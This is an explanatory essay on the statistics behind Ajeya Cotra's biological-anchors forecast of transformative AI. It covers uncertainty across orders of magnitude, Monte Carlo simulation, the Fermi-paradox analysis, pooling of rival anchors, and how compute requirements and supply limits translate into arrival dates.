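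Cotra considered horizon length her largest source of uncertainty, but it adds little to the uncertainty within each neural network anchor. There it has a log-uniform distribution 3 OOM wide, with a standard deviation of 0.87 OOM, which raises the total standard deviation from 3.6 to 3.7 OOM. Over the full range from one subjective second to 32 years, its standard deviation would be 2.6 OOM and the total about 4.4. Cotra divided that range into three anchors, which moved most of the uncertainty about horizon length out of the multiplication and into the weights she gave the anchors.

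### Monte Carlo simulation

The square-root rule gives a standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, and the algebra becomes awkward when some inputs are skewed or depend on others. Forecasters therefore usually use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer does the multiplication many times with random inputs:

1. Choose a distribution for each input, and decide which inputs depend on others.
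2. Draw one random value for each independent input, then calculate the dependent ones from those values.
3. Multiply the values and save the result.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times.
5. Sort the results. The middle one is the median, and the values 5% of the way from each end mark the 90% interval.

The treatment of F and P affects the result in the second step. Suppose one draw for the medium-horizon anchor gives an F of 1e17, ten times the median, and an H of 1e4 seconds. If P rises with F, it becomes 3e15. With α at 0.8, the number of data points rises to about 6e14, and the requirement is 6e35 FLOP. If the computer draws P separately, P could just as easily be 3e13, and the requirement would be 1.6e34 FLOP.

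Over thousands of draws, this choice has a large effect on the extremes but does not change the median. With the standard deviations above, the medium-horizon anchor has about a 4% chance of a requirement below 1e28 FLOP if F and P move together, and about 0.8% if they vary independently. Cotra also adjusted for amounts of computation that developers had already tried, which would reduce both probabilities.

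More draws reduce the simulation's random error but do not correct a badly chosen input distribution. With 10,000 draws, an estimated probability of 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, which is far less than the difference that switching between reasonable inputs can make.

### Why the mean is far above the median

Suppose a training requirement is equally likely to be 1e28, 1e30 or 1e32 FLOP. The median is 1e30, but the mean is about 3.4e31 because the largest value contributes almost all of the total. The effect is stronger for a log-normal distribution, which has no largest value. If its standard deviation is s OOM, its mean is about 1.15 × s² OOM above its median, where 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10.

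| Standard deviation (OOM) | Mean divided by median | Chance that the true value is below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 72% |
| 1 | 14 | 87% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 99% |
| 3.6 | 8e14 | 99.998% |

At a standard deviation of 2 OOM, the mean is 4.6 OOM above the median, and the forecaster is 99% sure that the true value is lower, so the mean would be a strange best guess. Monte Carlo simulations also estimate it poorly. Half of the mean comes from values more than 9.2 OOM above the median, which turn up about twice in a million draws, so a simulation with 10,000 draws will usually miss them and report a mean that is much too low. Estimating the median doesn't require these rare draws, and for independent log-normal factors, the median of the product is the product of their medians.

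One of Cotra's inputs, the effective horizon length, is also an average over many powers of ten, because a transformative model would have to learn some skills that show results in seconds and others that take years. One of the models of training she considered has ten horizon lengths, from 1 second to 1e9 seconds, each ten times the last. A fraction q of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. Even in the second case, more than half of the average comes from the data points with the longest horizon, although they make up only about one in two million. Cotra did not know which picture of training was right, and said that different intuitions about this seemed to be an important cause of disagreement about the date.

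### *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*

The Fermi paradox is a clear example of what can go wrong when people multiply single best guesses. In 1950, Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply many civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the puzzle comes mostly from treating very uncertain numbers as though they were known.

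Sandberg and colleagues began with a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product of the best guesses is one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 inhabited ones, and the chance of it having none is 3.7e-44. But when they drew the nine factors at random, the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the draws.

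The square-root rule explains most of the change. Each factor has a standard deviation of 0.43 OOM, which gives the product a standard deviation of 1.3 OOM. The mean number of inhabited stars is still 100, but the median is only about 9, and a drop from 9 to just below 1 is less than one standard deviation. A few moderately low factors are therefore enough to make an empty galaxy quite likely, which the single best guess did not reflect.

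Sandberg and colleagues then turned to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, by multiplying seven factors. These include the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and the number of years for which a civilisation remains detectable. Published estimates of N ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them were above 100. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly drew a published value for each factor at random and multiplied the values together. The resulting N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but there was a 30% chance that it was below 1, in which case we are probably alone in the galaxy.

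Published guesses are a poor measure of how much anyone knows, so the team also chose its own distributions, using log-uniform ones for six of the factors. It derived the seventh, the fraction of planets with life, from a log-normal distribution for the rate at which life begins, with a median of one event per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 OOM. The mean of N was 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. The probability that N was below 1 rose to 52%, and the probability that it was below 1e-10, in which case we are probably alone in the observable universe, was 38%.

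A hand calculation comes close to the last figure. The other six factors multiply to a median of about 3,000 civilisations, and their combined standard deviation of 2.6 OOM is negligible next to the 50 OOM for the rate at which life begins. For N to be below 1e-10, that rate has to be at least about 13.5 OOM below its median. This is only 0.27 standard deviations, so the probability is about 39%.

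The factor with the widest range also changes most when new evidence shifts the estimate of the product. When Sandberg and colleagues accounted for the failure to detect aliens, the median fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 1e37, depending on what they assumed that failure ruled out, while the median lifetime of a civilisation fell by a factor of at most about 2. They concluded that the failure to detect aliens is very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon go extinct.

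### Objections to the result

Critics object that the 50 OOM of uncertainty given to the origin of life accounts for almost the whole result and is poorly justified. It rests partly on a comparison with how long a protein would take to fold by random search, and early life may have had some unknown chemistry that made the process much faster. Sandberg and colleagues showed how much depends on this factor by setting all the others to the most optimistic published values. They still found a 41% chance that N was below 1 and a 32% chance that it was below 1e-10. They considered this a sign that the result was robust, but it also means that anyone who rejects the distribution for this factor has little reason to accept the paper's main figures.

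If the fraction of planets with life is instead log-uniform between 0.01 and 1, N is at least 1e-7 even when every factor takes its lowest possible value, so the chance that N is below 1e-10 falls from 38% to zero. The chance that N is below 1 falls only to about 20%. The argument about the galaxy therefore still holds with this much narrower range, but the one about the observable universe doesn't.

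Another objection is that widening the range for a fraction mostly adds very low values, because a fraction cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small. Discovering that life might begin in some additional way could then widen the range and lower the typical estimate, even though an extra route should make life more common. A careful forecaster would correct for this by moving the whole distribution up as well as widening it. Training requirements have no such ceiling, and widening a log-normal distribution for F or P makes very high and very low requirements more likely by the same amount and leaves the median unchanged.

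The factors might also be correlated. Sandberg and colleagues treated them as independent, but they note that Häggström and Verendel showed that enough correlation can change such arguments. They tested two examples, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts sterilising many planets at once, and found only a modest effect. Some of the disagreement about the individual factors probably cancels in the product, since astronomers differ over whether certain conditions belong in the number of habitable planets or in the fraction of them with life. An author who counts a rare condition in the first factor should leave it out of the second.

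## Merging rival anchors into one distribution

Cotra's six anchors are rival answers to the same question, so Cotra combined them in a mixture rather than multiplying them together. A mixture is a weighted average of the anchors' probabilities for each amount of computation. A Monte Carlo simulation samples from it by picking an anchor at random, with a 30% chance of picking the medium-horizon one, and then drawing a training requirement from that anchor's distribution alone.

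A mixture is also different from an average of repeated measurements. If two biologists independently count the synapses in a brain, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 OOM, the average of their results on a logarithmic scale has a standard deviation of 0.4/√2 = 0.28 OOM, because both are measuring the same number and some of their errors cancel. But if the lifetime anchor is right, the evolution anchor is wrong, and its error doesn't cancel anything. When anchors are far apart, their mixture is wider than any one of them.

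Forecasters sometimes combine estimates in a mixture and also compare them to check robustness. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that regularly updates its AI forecasts, used a weighted mixture to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. This is an AI that the leading AI company would value more for programming than all its human programmers. The group estimated the effective compute required by separately extrapolating three trends: the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speedup that AI gives programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. All three gave similar dates, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness.

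A mixture of three similar distributions is about as wide as each one, so any extra confidence from combining them has to come from treating the methods as independent measurements. They are only partly independent, because the same people guessed the inputs for all of them and each method relies on the same model of growth in effective compute. The group says that, with one exception, its members tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admits they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

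### Where the median falls

A rough way to find the median of a mixture is to add up the anchors' weights, starting from the lowest anchor, until the total reaches 50%. In Cotra's mixture, the total is 5% after the lifetime anchor, 25% after the short-horizon anchor, 35% after the genome anchor and 65% after the medium-horizon anchor. The 50% point is therefore halfway through the medium-horizon anchor, near its own median of 3e34 FLOP. The remaining 35% is above that anchor and includes 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

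Removing the lifetime and evolution anchors leaves 85 points, with 30 below the medium-horizon anchor and 25 above it. The halfway point, 42.5, is still inside that anchor, about two fifths of the way up.

This count treats the anchors as separate blocks, although they overlap a lot. A closer estimate gives each anchor a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 OOM, centred on the median in Cotra's text. (She puts the short horizon at 1e31 and the long horizon at 1e38, each 1 OOM further from the middle than in Epoch AI's summary.) The mixture has a median of about 1.6e35 FLOP. Removing the two extreme anchors lowers it by only 0.3 OOM, to 8e34. Cotra's actual distributions have different widths and some are skewed, so these figures only illustrate the effect of the weights.

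The mean is far less stable than the median. Even if the evolution anchor were a single value of 1e41 FLOP, its 10% weight would contribute 1e40 FLOP to the mean, about 5 OOM above the median. If the other anchors were single values too, removing the evolution anchor would lower the mean by almost 3 OOM. The full mixture has no definite mean, because Cotra gave no figure for the case in which all the anchors are too low. The median can still be calculated, because it only requires knowing that this case lies at the top of the distribution.

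The exact position of an extreme anchor hardly affects the median either. One criticism of the evolution anchor is that each worm needs a detailed environment, which could raise the anchor from 1e41 to 1e48 FLOP. In the log-normal example, this would raise the mixture's median by about 0.1 OOM.

### Moving weight between anchors

Cotra set some of the weights by subtraction. She first estimated a 90% chance that the evolution anchor or one requiring less compute would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute would be. She then gave 65 percentage points to the four lowest anchors, which left 15 for the long-horizon anchor and 10 for the evolution anchor. She could imagine someone lowering the 80% to about a third, and she thought it might be defensible to raise the chance that every anchor is too low from 10% to 25%.

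The table shows how these and other changes affect the median in the log-normal example.

| Change to the weights | Median requirement (FLOP) | Change (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6e35 | 0 |
| Remove the lifetime and evolution anchors | 8e34 | −0.3 |
| Give all 90 points to the medium horizon | 1.1e35 | −0.1 |
| Move 20 points from the medium to the short horizon | 1.8e34 | −0.9 |
| Move evolution's 10 points to the lifetime anchor | 8e33 | −1.3 |
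| Raise "all too low" to 25% and shrink the rest in proportion | 6e36 | +1.6 |
| Lower "long horizon or cheaper" to a third and give the difference to evolution | 4e39 | +4.4 |

The median moves most when weight shifts from one side of it to the other. Cotra thought someone else could reasonably believe either increase in the table, and the two are 2.8 OOM apart. The median's stability therefore depends on accepting weights close to hers.

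In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040. She had originally expected a transformative model to need to learn complicated new skills efficiently, which might take long training horizons. By 2022 she thought that automating most machine learning research would be enough, and that a model could learn to do this mainly from short examples, which made short horizons more plausible.

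Cotra also added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about 1 subjective second. The old short-horizon anchor had a median of about 32 seconds, so the new one needs about 1.5 OOM less computation. If the new anchor took 10 points of weight from the medium horizon and 10 from the long one in the log-normal example, the mixture's median would fall by 1.7 OOM. Only part of Cotra's ten-year change came from the anchors. She also raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly 10, and expected more investment in research as AI became profitable.

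### Two ways to average distributions

Statisticians call the weighted average behind a mixture a linear pool. For each possible requirement x, it gives the probability

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + …

where p₁ is the first anchor's distribution and w₁ is its weight. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which is the same as taking a weighted geometric mean:

p(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × …

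The symbol ∝ means that the forecaster then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The two rules can give very different answers. Suppose there are only two anchors, at 1e30 and 1e38 FLOP, with equal weights and each with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude.

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Median (FLOP) | 1e34 | 1e34 |
| 90% interval (FLOP) | 3e27 to 4e40 | 5e30 to 2e37 |
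| Chance of being within a factor of ten of 1e34 | 6% | 38% |
| Chance of being below 1e30 | 25% | 2% |

The linear pool has two peaks, and the disagreement between the anchors makes it wider. The logarithmic pool has one peak and is no wider than either anchor, so the 8 OOM between them has no effect on its width. Its most likely value is 1e34, although the range around that value has only a 6% chance under each anchor. A logarithmic pool might suit two experts with imprecise estimates of the same quantity, who would both accept a value in between. It makes much less sense when one anchor is supposed to be right and the other wrong.

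In this example, the linear pool's median is very sensitive to the weights because it falls in the gap between the peaks, where there is little probability. Raising the weight of the lower anchor from 50% to 60% lowers the median from 1e34 to about 9e31, more than 2 OOM. Cotra's median is steadier because her most heavily weighted anchor is in the middle. A forecaster who split all their weight evenly between the lifetime and evolution anchors would have a median almost as central as hers but much less reason to rely on it.

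For Cotra's six anchors, leaving out the case in which all are too low, linear and logarithmic pooling both give a median of about 3e34 FLOP if each anchor has a standard deviation of 4 OOM. The linear pool has a standard deviation of 5.3 OOM, while the logarithmic pool stays at 4. A logarithmic pool gives zero probability to any value that has zero probability under one hypothesis, however likely it is under the others. Including the excluded case, which puts the requirement above every anchor, would therefore rule out everything the anchors predict.

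### Requirements already passed

Before mixing the anchors, Cotra lowered the probability of compute requirements that developers could already have met. AlphaStar, the largest training run of 2019, used about 1e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Companies could have afforded far more, so Cotra thought a run of that size, or a few orders of magnitude larger, was probably not enough.

She set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero and left requirements above 1e27 unchanged. Between those values the discount shrank gradually, so a requirement of 1e25 kept half its original probability. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of each of the others'. She then rescaled each anchor's distribution to add up to 1.

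Rescaling hides that loss, so the forecaster also has to lower the anchor's weight. By Bayes' rule, if an anchor keeps 70% of its probability, the forecaster should multiply its weight by 0.7 and then rescale all the weights. Cotra described the evidence against the lifetime anchor as almost a factor of 2, a little more than the 1.4 that a 30% loss implies. She chose the anchor's final weight of 5% by judgement.

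Discarding low values can raise the median even when nothing near it has changed. If a fraction f of the probability lies below the cut, the new median is the value that used to be at percentile 50 × (1 + f). For example, if a forecaster has a single log-normal distribution with a median of 1e35 FLOP and discards everything below 1e23, the new median will be above 1e35.

| Standard deviation (OOM) | Probability below 1e23 | Increase in the median (OOM) |
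|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.05 |
| 8 | 6.7% | 0.7 |
| 12 | 16% | 2.4 |

Ruling out the low end of the range hardly moves the median when the standard deviation is 5 OOM, but when it is 8 OOM, the median rises by 0.7 OOM, to the old 53.3rd percentile. Widening the range to express more ignorance therefore also raises the median requirement, because only the probability added at the bottom has already been ruled out.

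The cut also has to move up as developers train larger systems. If they reached the equivalent of 1e29 FLOP with 2020 methods and still had no transformative AI, the median would rise by 0.7 OOM even for the distribution with a standard deviation of 5 OOM.

### Requirements above every anchor

The 10% at the other end covers the possibility that even 1e41 FLOP and suitable training environments would not be enough. Cotra kept it low partly because machine learning had already matched some of evolution's results with a tiny fraction of the computation. By her estimate, training AlphaStar took less computation than our ancestors' brains performed in one second. If artificial training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

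She also doubted that experts could confidently predict the failure of a training run almost twenty OOM larger than anyone could afford, since most had never considered one. That is a reasonable argument against near-certainty in either direction, but it does little to help choose between 10% and 25%. In the log-normal example, the higher figure raises the median by 1.6 OOM.

Cotra had to put the 10% somewhere when she plotted the mixture, so she drew an arbitrary distribution to the right of the anchors. Its position doesn't affect her dates, because the 10% case never produces a date before 2100.

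Cotra gave 10% weight to the possibility that every anchor is too low, but no matching weight to the possibility that every anchor is too high. This raises the median in the example by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, whereas 10% on each side would cancel out. The omission is defensible for the methods of 2020, because a requirement well below the lifetime anchor would mostly fall in the range of compute that developers had already tried.

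### Whether the extreme anchors cancel

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that the strangest anchors did little harm to the forecast. He writes that the highest and lowest cancel out, leaving an average close to the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. Keeping only that anchor barely changes the estimates. He was unsure whether the method had worked as intended or Cotra had been lucky.

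The arithmetic supports him on the median. In the log-normal example, keeping only the medium-horizon anchor and the 10% for "all too low" changes the median by just 0.1 OOM. But the highest and lowest anchors don't cancel by themselves, because they are equally far from the medium-horizon anchor (6.5 OOM above and below) and the highest, evolution, has twice the weight of the lowest. The weights balance only when all the anchors are counted, with 35 points on each side. Cotra chose those weights by judgement, so using many anchors does not guarantee a balance.

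The full mixture and the medium-horizon anchor have almost the same median but differ in the tails. In the example, the mixture gives an 18% chance that the requirement is below 1e30 FLOP, while the medium-horizon anchor, with the same 10% set aside, gives 12%. That difference matters to someone who cares mainly about an early arrival.

Critics of Alexander's argument reply that absurd extremes are a reason to distrust the process that produced the middle estimate. One critic gives the deliberately ridiculous example of an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with a low scenario that depends on the return of Christ and a high scenario that depends on aliens sharing their technology. Even if the economist explained that the two scenarios cancel out, a prime minister would still want a different economist.

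The evolution anchor is in one respect more defensible than the comparison suggests. Evolution did produce intelligence, so the computation it took is a reasonable choice for a cautious upper estimate, even if counting worms is a crude way to calculate it. A mistake in the worm count also can't affect the medium-horizon anchor, which doesn't use it.

The critics' suspicion is better justified where the anchors share inputs. Every anchor except evolution uses the same estimate of the brain's speed, and these anchors have 80% of the weight. If that estimate were 1 OOM too low, correcting it would raise the mixture's median by about 1.6 OOM, because a larger model also needs more data. The adjustment from a brain to a model built by engineers has a similar effect, and Schneider-Joseph criticised this step in the comment Scott Alexander passed on. Adding more anchors that use the same adjustment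 would not average out an error in it.

Cotra's median doesn't depend much on the extreme anchors, but the fact that they balance each other isn't evidence that the middle is right. That evidence has to come from the medium-horizon anchor itself, and so far it is mixed. Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and by early 2026 they could do tasks that take hours. He also cites a guess by the AI Futures team that AI would need to handle tasks lasting weeks to months before it could seriously speed up its own development.

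But the length of a task that a model can complete differs from its effective horizon length. Cotra's short-horizon anchor allows for a model that learns from brief examples and can then plan over much longer periods. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, with a horizon of about a second, so their success at tasks lasting hours is arguably evidence for that anchor. Developers also train recent models on longer tasks, however, which weakens this evidence. A forecaster who still found it convincing might move all 30 points from the medium to the short horizon, which would lower the median in the example by about 1.5 OOM.

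## Converting a compute requirement into a date

Converting orders of magnitude of compute into years takes simple algebra. At the long-run growth rates Cotra expected, lowering the median requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by less than four years.

### Years per order of magnitude

Suppose the effective compute available to developers starts at S₀ and grows by the same multiple every year. On a logarithmic scale this growth is a straight line, so after t years the supply S(t) satisfies

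log₁₀ S(t) = log₁₀ S₀ + g × t

where g is the growth rate in OOM a year. Developers can afford the training run once S(t) reaches the requirement R. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

t = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ S₀) / g

The wait in years is the gap (the part in brackets) divided by the growth rate, g. If R is ten times larger than the forecaster thought, its logarithm rises by 1 and the wait grows by 1/g years. This delay is the same whether R rises from 1e28 to 1e29 or from 1e40 to 1e41, although the second increase is a trillion times larger.

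The forecaster finds g by adding the growth rates of spending, hardware and algorithms. A quantity that doubles every d years grows by 0.301/d OOM a year, because the logarithm of 2 is 0.301. Cotra assumed that hardware prices would halve every 2.5 years and that spending on the largest training run would double every 2 years. Her halving time for algorithms ranged from 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor, and 2.5 is a reasonable single figure.

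| Source of growth | Time to double or halve (years) | Growth (OOM a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| Better algorithms | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| More spending | 2 | 0.15 |
| Effective compute | | 0.39 |

At 0.39 OOM a year, effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year, and each extra OOM in the requirement costs about 2.6 years.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same structure and produces a probability for each year, although its requirement doesn't come from biology.

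The spending figure in the table is the least like a measured trend. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, describes how Cotra derived it from what companies could afford. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. The relevant companies had $50–100 billion in cash and market values about ten times as large, so she thought one of them could put hundreds of billions into a single project by 2040. Computation for the final training run might take a tenth to a half of that, or about $100 billion. Spending would then rise a hundredfold over 15 years, doubling every 2.3 years. Hadshar gives Cotra's doubling time as 2 years in one place and 2.5 in another, but for a gap of 12 OOM, the choice between them changes the date by less than three years.

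Dividing by the growth rate makes errors seem small only when growth is fast. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big. The largest ships had doubled from 100 to 200 metres in about 15 years. Assuming a doubling every 18 years and a Moon 350 kilometres across, the scientist predicts spaceships in 2052. The real Moon is about ten times wider, and correcting that error delays the forecast by 60 years because ships grow so slowly. Correcting the same tenfold error in Cotra's requirement would delay the forecast by only 2.6 years. Alexander's joke is that size was the wrong thing to measure, and converting a requirement into a date doesn't reveal that mistake, whether growth is fast or slow.

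A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* recalls refusing to publish an estimate in a 2015 market report on carbon fibre in cars, because reasonable assumptions gave answers more than 3 OOM apart. The commenter thought publishing Cotra's estimate with so many caveats had been a mistake. But a market estimate that ranges from a million dollars to a billion is useless to a manufacturer, whereas a 3 OOM range in a training requirement changes the predicted date by less than eight years.

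### An example forecast

In a simplified version of Cotra's forecast, effective compute starts at 1e23 FLOP in 2020, about the size of the AlphaStar training run, and grows by 0.39 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. The compute requirement has a log-normal distribution with a median of 1e35 FLOP and a standard deviation of 3 OOM. Growing the 12 OOM from the 2020 level to the median requirement takes about 31 years, so the median date is about 2051.

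The 90% interval for the requirement runs from about 1e30 to 9e39 FLOP, a range of nearly ten OOM. For the date, it runs from 2038 to 2063. Changing only the standard deviation gives these results:

| Standard deviation (OOM) | 90% interval, requirement (FLOP) | 90% interval, date | Median date | Chance before 2030 | Chance before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2e33 to 4e36 | 2046 to 2055 | 2051 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
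| 3 | 1e30 to 9e39 | 2038 to 2063 | 2051 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 5 | 6e26 to 2e43 | 2030 to 2072 | 2051 | 5% | 20% |

The three forecasts have the same median, but for someone deciding whether to prepare for transformative AI before 2030, the last gives a probability more than ten times as high as the one above it. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that her forecast leaves out a lot of uncertainty. A reader replied that adding uncertainty raises the probability of very early arrival as well as very late arrival, so anyone who accepts the critique should consider arrival by 2030 more likely.

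The example also explains why the anchors' dates agree, which made Alexander nervous. At this growth rate, the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 FLOP gives 2033, and the evolution anchor's 1e41 gives 2066. All six anchors give dates within twenty years of 2050, as would any requirement between 1e27 and 1e42 FLOP. Numbers picked at random from that range would agree just as well, so the agreement is very weak evidence that the anchors are right.

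The example simplifies Cotra's model by replacing her mixture of six anchors with one bell curve and leaving out the 10% chance that all six are too low. It also uses a constant growth rate, whereas she expected spending to rise about a thousandfold between 2020 and 2025 and much more slowly afterwards. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander gives her expected growth as 3.6 times a year. At that rate, a gap of 12 OOM would close by 2042, so growth in her model must have slowed before its median date.

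By mid-century, the differences in growth between the example and Cotra's assumptions roughly cancel. In 2052, her assumptions allow a training run costing about $500 billion, with each dollar buying about 7e20 FLOP and algorithms 1,000 times as efficient as in 2020. That is equivalent to about 4e35 FLOP with 2020 methods, and the example reaches 3e35 in the same year. The example is therefore a fair guide to her median date but a poor one to much later dates.

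### Why a wider range leaves the median date alone

The median date stays at 2051 in the table because a larger requirement always takes longer to reach. The supply reaches the median requirement in 2051, so transformative AI arrives by then if the actual requirement is at or below the median, and later if it is above. There is a 50% chance that the requirement is at or below its median, so there is a 50% chance of arrival by 2051.

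Any distribution with a median of 1e35 FLOP, however wide or lopsided, gives a median date of 2051. Other percentiles convert the same way, so the 5th percentile of the requirement becomes the 5th percentile of the date. The supply doesn't have to grow at a constant rate, as long as it keeps growing and eventually reaches m. The argument does assume that the forecaster knows the supply curve, and errors in the growth rate are a separate source of uncertainty.

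A forecaster who averages the possible compute requirements before converting them to a date will get a later date whenever the range widens. With a standard deviation of 3 OOM, the mean requirement is 10.4 OOM above the median, and the supply doesn't reach it until 2077. With a standard deviation of 5 OOM, that date moves to 2124. Converting each possible requirement to a date first and then averaging the dates gives 2051 in both cases, because the supply line is straight and the distribution is symmetrical.

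The proof also assumes that the centre of the distribution stays fixed, but people who become less certain often also shift their estimates in one direction. Suppose a forecaster decides there is a 20% chance that no requirement in the original distribution would be enough, and scales the original probabilities down to total 80%. The new median is the old 62.5th percentile. The median date becomes 2.4 years later if the standard deviation is 3 OOM and 4.1 years later if it is 5 OOM. As with discarding requirements that developers have already met, the median moves further when the distribution is wider, so width can affect the median date once another change has shifted the distribution.

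The median of a log-uniform distribution is the midpoint of its bounds on a logarithmic scale. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes her combined distribution as giving non-negligible probability to requirements from 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP. A forecaster who claimed to know only those bounds, and so used a log-uniform distribution, would have a median of 1e37 FLOP and a median date of 2056. Raising the upper bound to 1e60 FLOP, the figure for simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules, would move the median date to 2069.

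Each order of magnitude added to one end of the range moves the median date by 1.3 years. To keep the median at 2056 while raising the upper bound to 1e60 FLOP, the forecaster would have to reduce the lower bound to 1e14 FLOP, which a single V100 GPU performs in one second. Nobody would accept a bound that low, so the range can only widen upwards, which moves the date. The median date from a log-uniform distribution follows directly from two numbers that the forecaster probably chose as rough outer limits, so it is less of a finding than it may appear.

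### Limits on the supply

Cotra expected growth in effective compute to slow eventually. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that hardware prices would level off after falling by six orders of magnitude, which would take about 50 years at the rate she assumed. She also assumed that nobody would spend more than 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy on a training run, a limit she took from the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Once spending reached that limit, it could grow only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year.

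Her limits on algorithmic progress varied between anchors because, as Hadshar quotes her, there should be less room to reduce a requirement that is already very low. The last column below assumes that progress continues at full speed until it reaches the limit.

| Anchor | Halving time (years) | Room for improvement (OOM) | Years until it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 | 2 | 23 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 | 2 | 20 |
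| Genome | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 | 4 | 27 |
| Evolution | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Suppose the example has similar limits, so that hardware prices can fall by 6 OOM and algorithms can improve by 3. Spending starts at $1 million, the approximate cost of AlphaStar, and can rise to 1% of US GDP (about $200 billion in 2020). Each time the supply reaches one of these limits, its line flattens, and an extra OOM of required compute delays the predicted date by more years.

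| Period | What is still growing | Growth (OOM a year) | Years for each extra OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2045 | Hardware, algorithms and spending | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 2045 to 2058 | Hardware and spending | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 2058 to 2070 | Hardware, and spending at the rate of GDP | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| After 2070 | Spending at the rate of GDP | 0.013 | 78 |

A tenfold error in the requirement shifts the predicted date by less than three years if the true date is in the 2030s, but by most of a century if it is after 2070. The limits therefore change the late dates much more than the early ones.

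| | Constant growth, 3 OOM | Constant growth, 5 OOM | With limits, 3 OOM | With limits, 5 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 2038 | 2030 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Median | 2051 | 2051 | 2053 | 2053 |
| 75th percentile | 2056 | 2059 | 2063 | 2103 |
| 95th percentile | 2063 | 2072 | After 2100 | After 2100 |
| Chance of arrival after 2100 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 13% | 25% |

The median moves by only about two and a half years because the supply covers almost 10 of the 12 orders of magnitude before it reaches any limit. Widening the distribution still leaves the median at 2053, but it moves the average date from 2074 to 2120 because a few very high requirements now take centuries to reach.

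These figures are close to Cotra's. She gave a 78% chance of arrival by 2100. Of the remaining 22 points, 10 belong to the case in which every anchor is too low, and the other 12 must come from requirements within the anchors that the supply doesn't reach in time. The match with the 13% in the table is partly luck, since the example uses one distribution and one limit for algorithms.

The limits also keep supply below the evolution anchor's median this century. In the example, supply reaches about 2e38 FLOP by 2100. Even with the 5 OOM of algorithmic progress that Cotra allowed for this anchor, it would reach only 2e40, a fifth of what the anchor requires.

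Alexander tested Cotra's spreadsheet in 2022 by changing several inputs. He lowered the spending limit from 1% of GDP to 0.1% and GDP growth from 3% to 2%. He also gave the lifetime anchor more weight and the genome anchor none, assumed faster progress in algorithms, and slowed the fall in hardware prices. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". But with these inputs, the long-horizon anchor gave only a 40% chance of arrival by 2100, and the evolution anchor probably gave no arrival this century. Some of his changes also made the date earlier while others made it later, so a small overall effect doesn't mean that each change had a small effect.

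Nobody knows when growth in the real supply will slow, and a slowdown affects only the dates after it. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that about 6 years' worth of recent scaling would take the next 20 to 25 years. If growth in hardware and spending slowed by that much in 2028, and algorithms kept improving at their old rate, the median date in the example with constant growth would move from 2051 to between 2070 and 2075. Actual growth in the early 2020s was faster than in the example, so these dates only illustrate that a slowdown well before the median can delay it by decades.

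Physical constraints probably allow fast growth until at least 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP will probably be possible by then, with electricity the most likely constraint, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. Effective compute in the example doesn't reach 2e29 until 2036, so these constraints give no reason to assume slower growth in the example before 2030.

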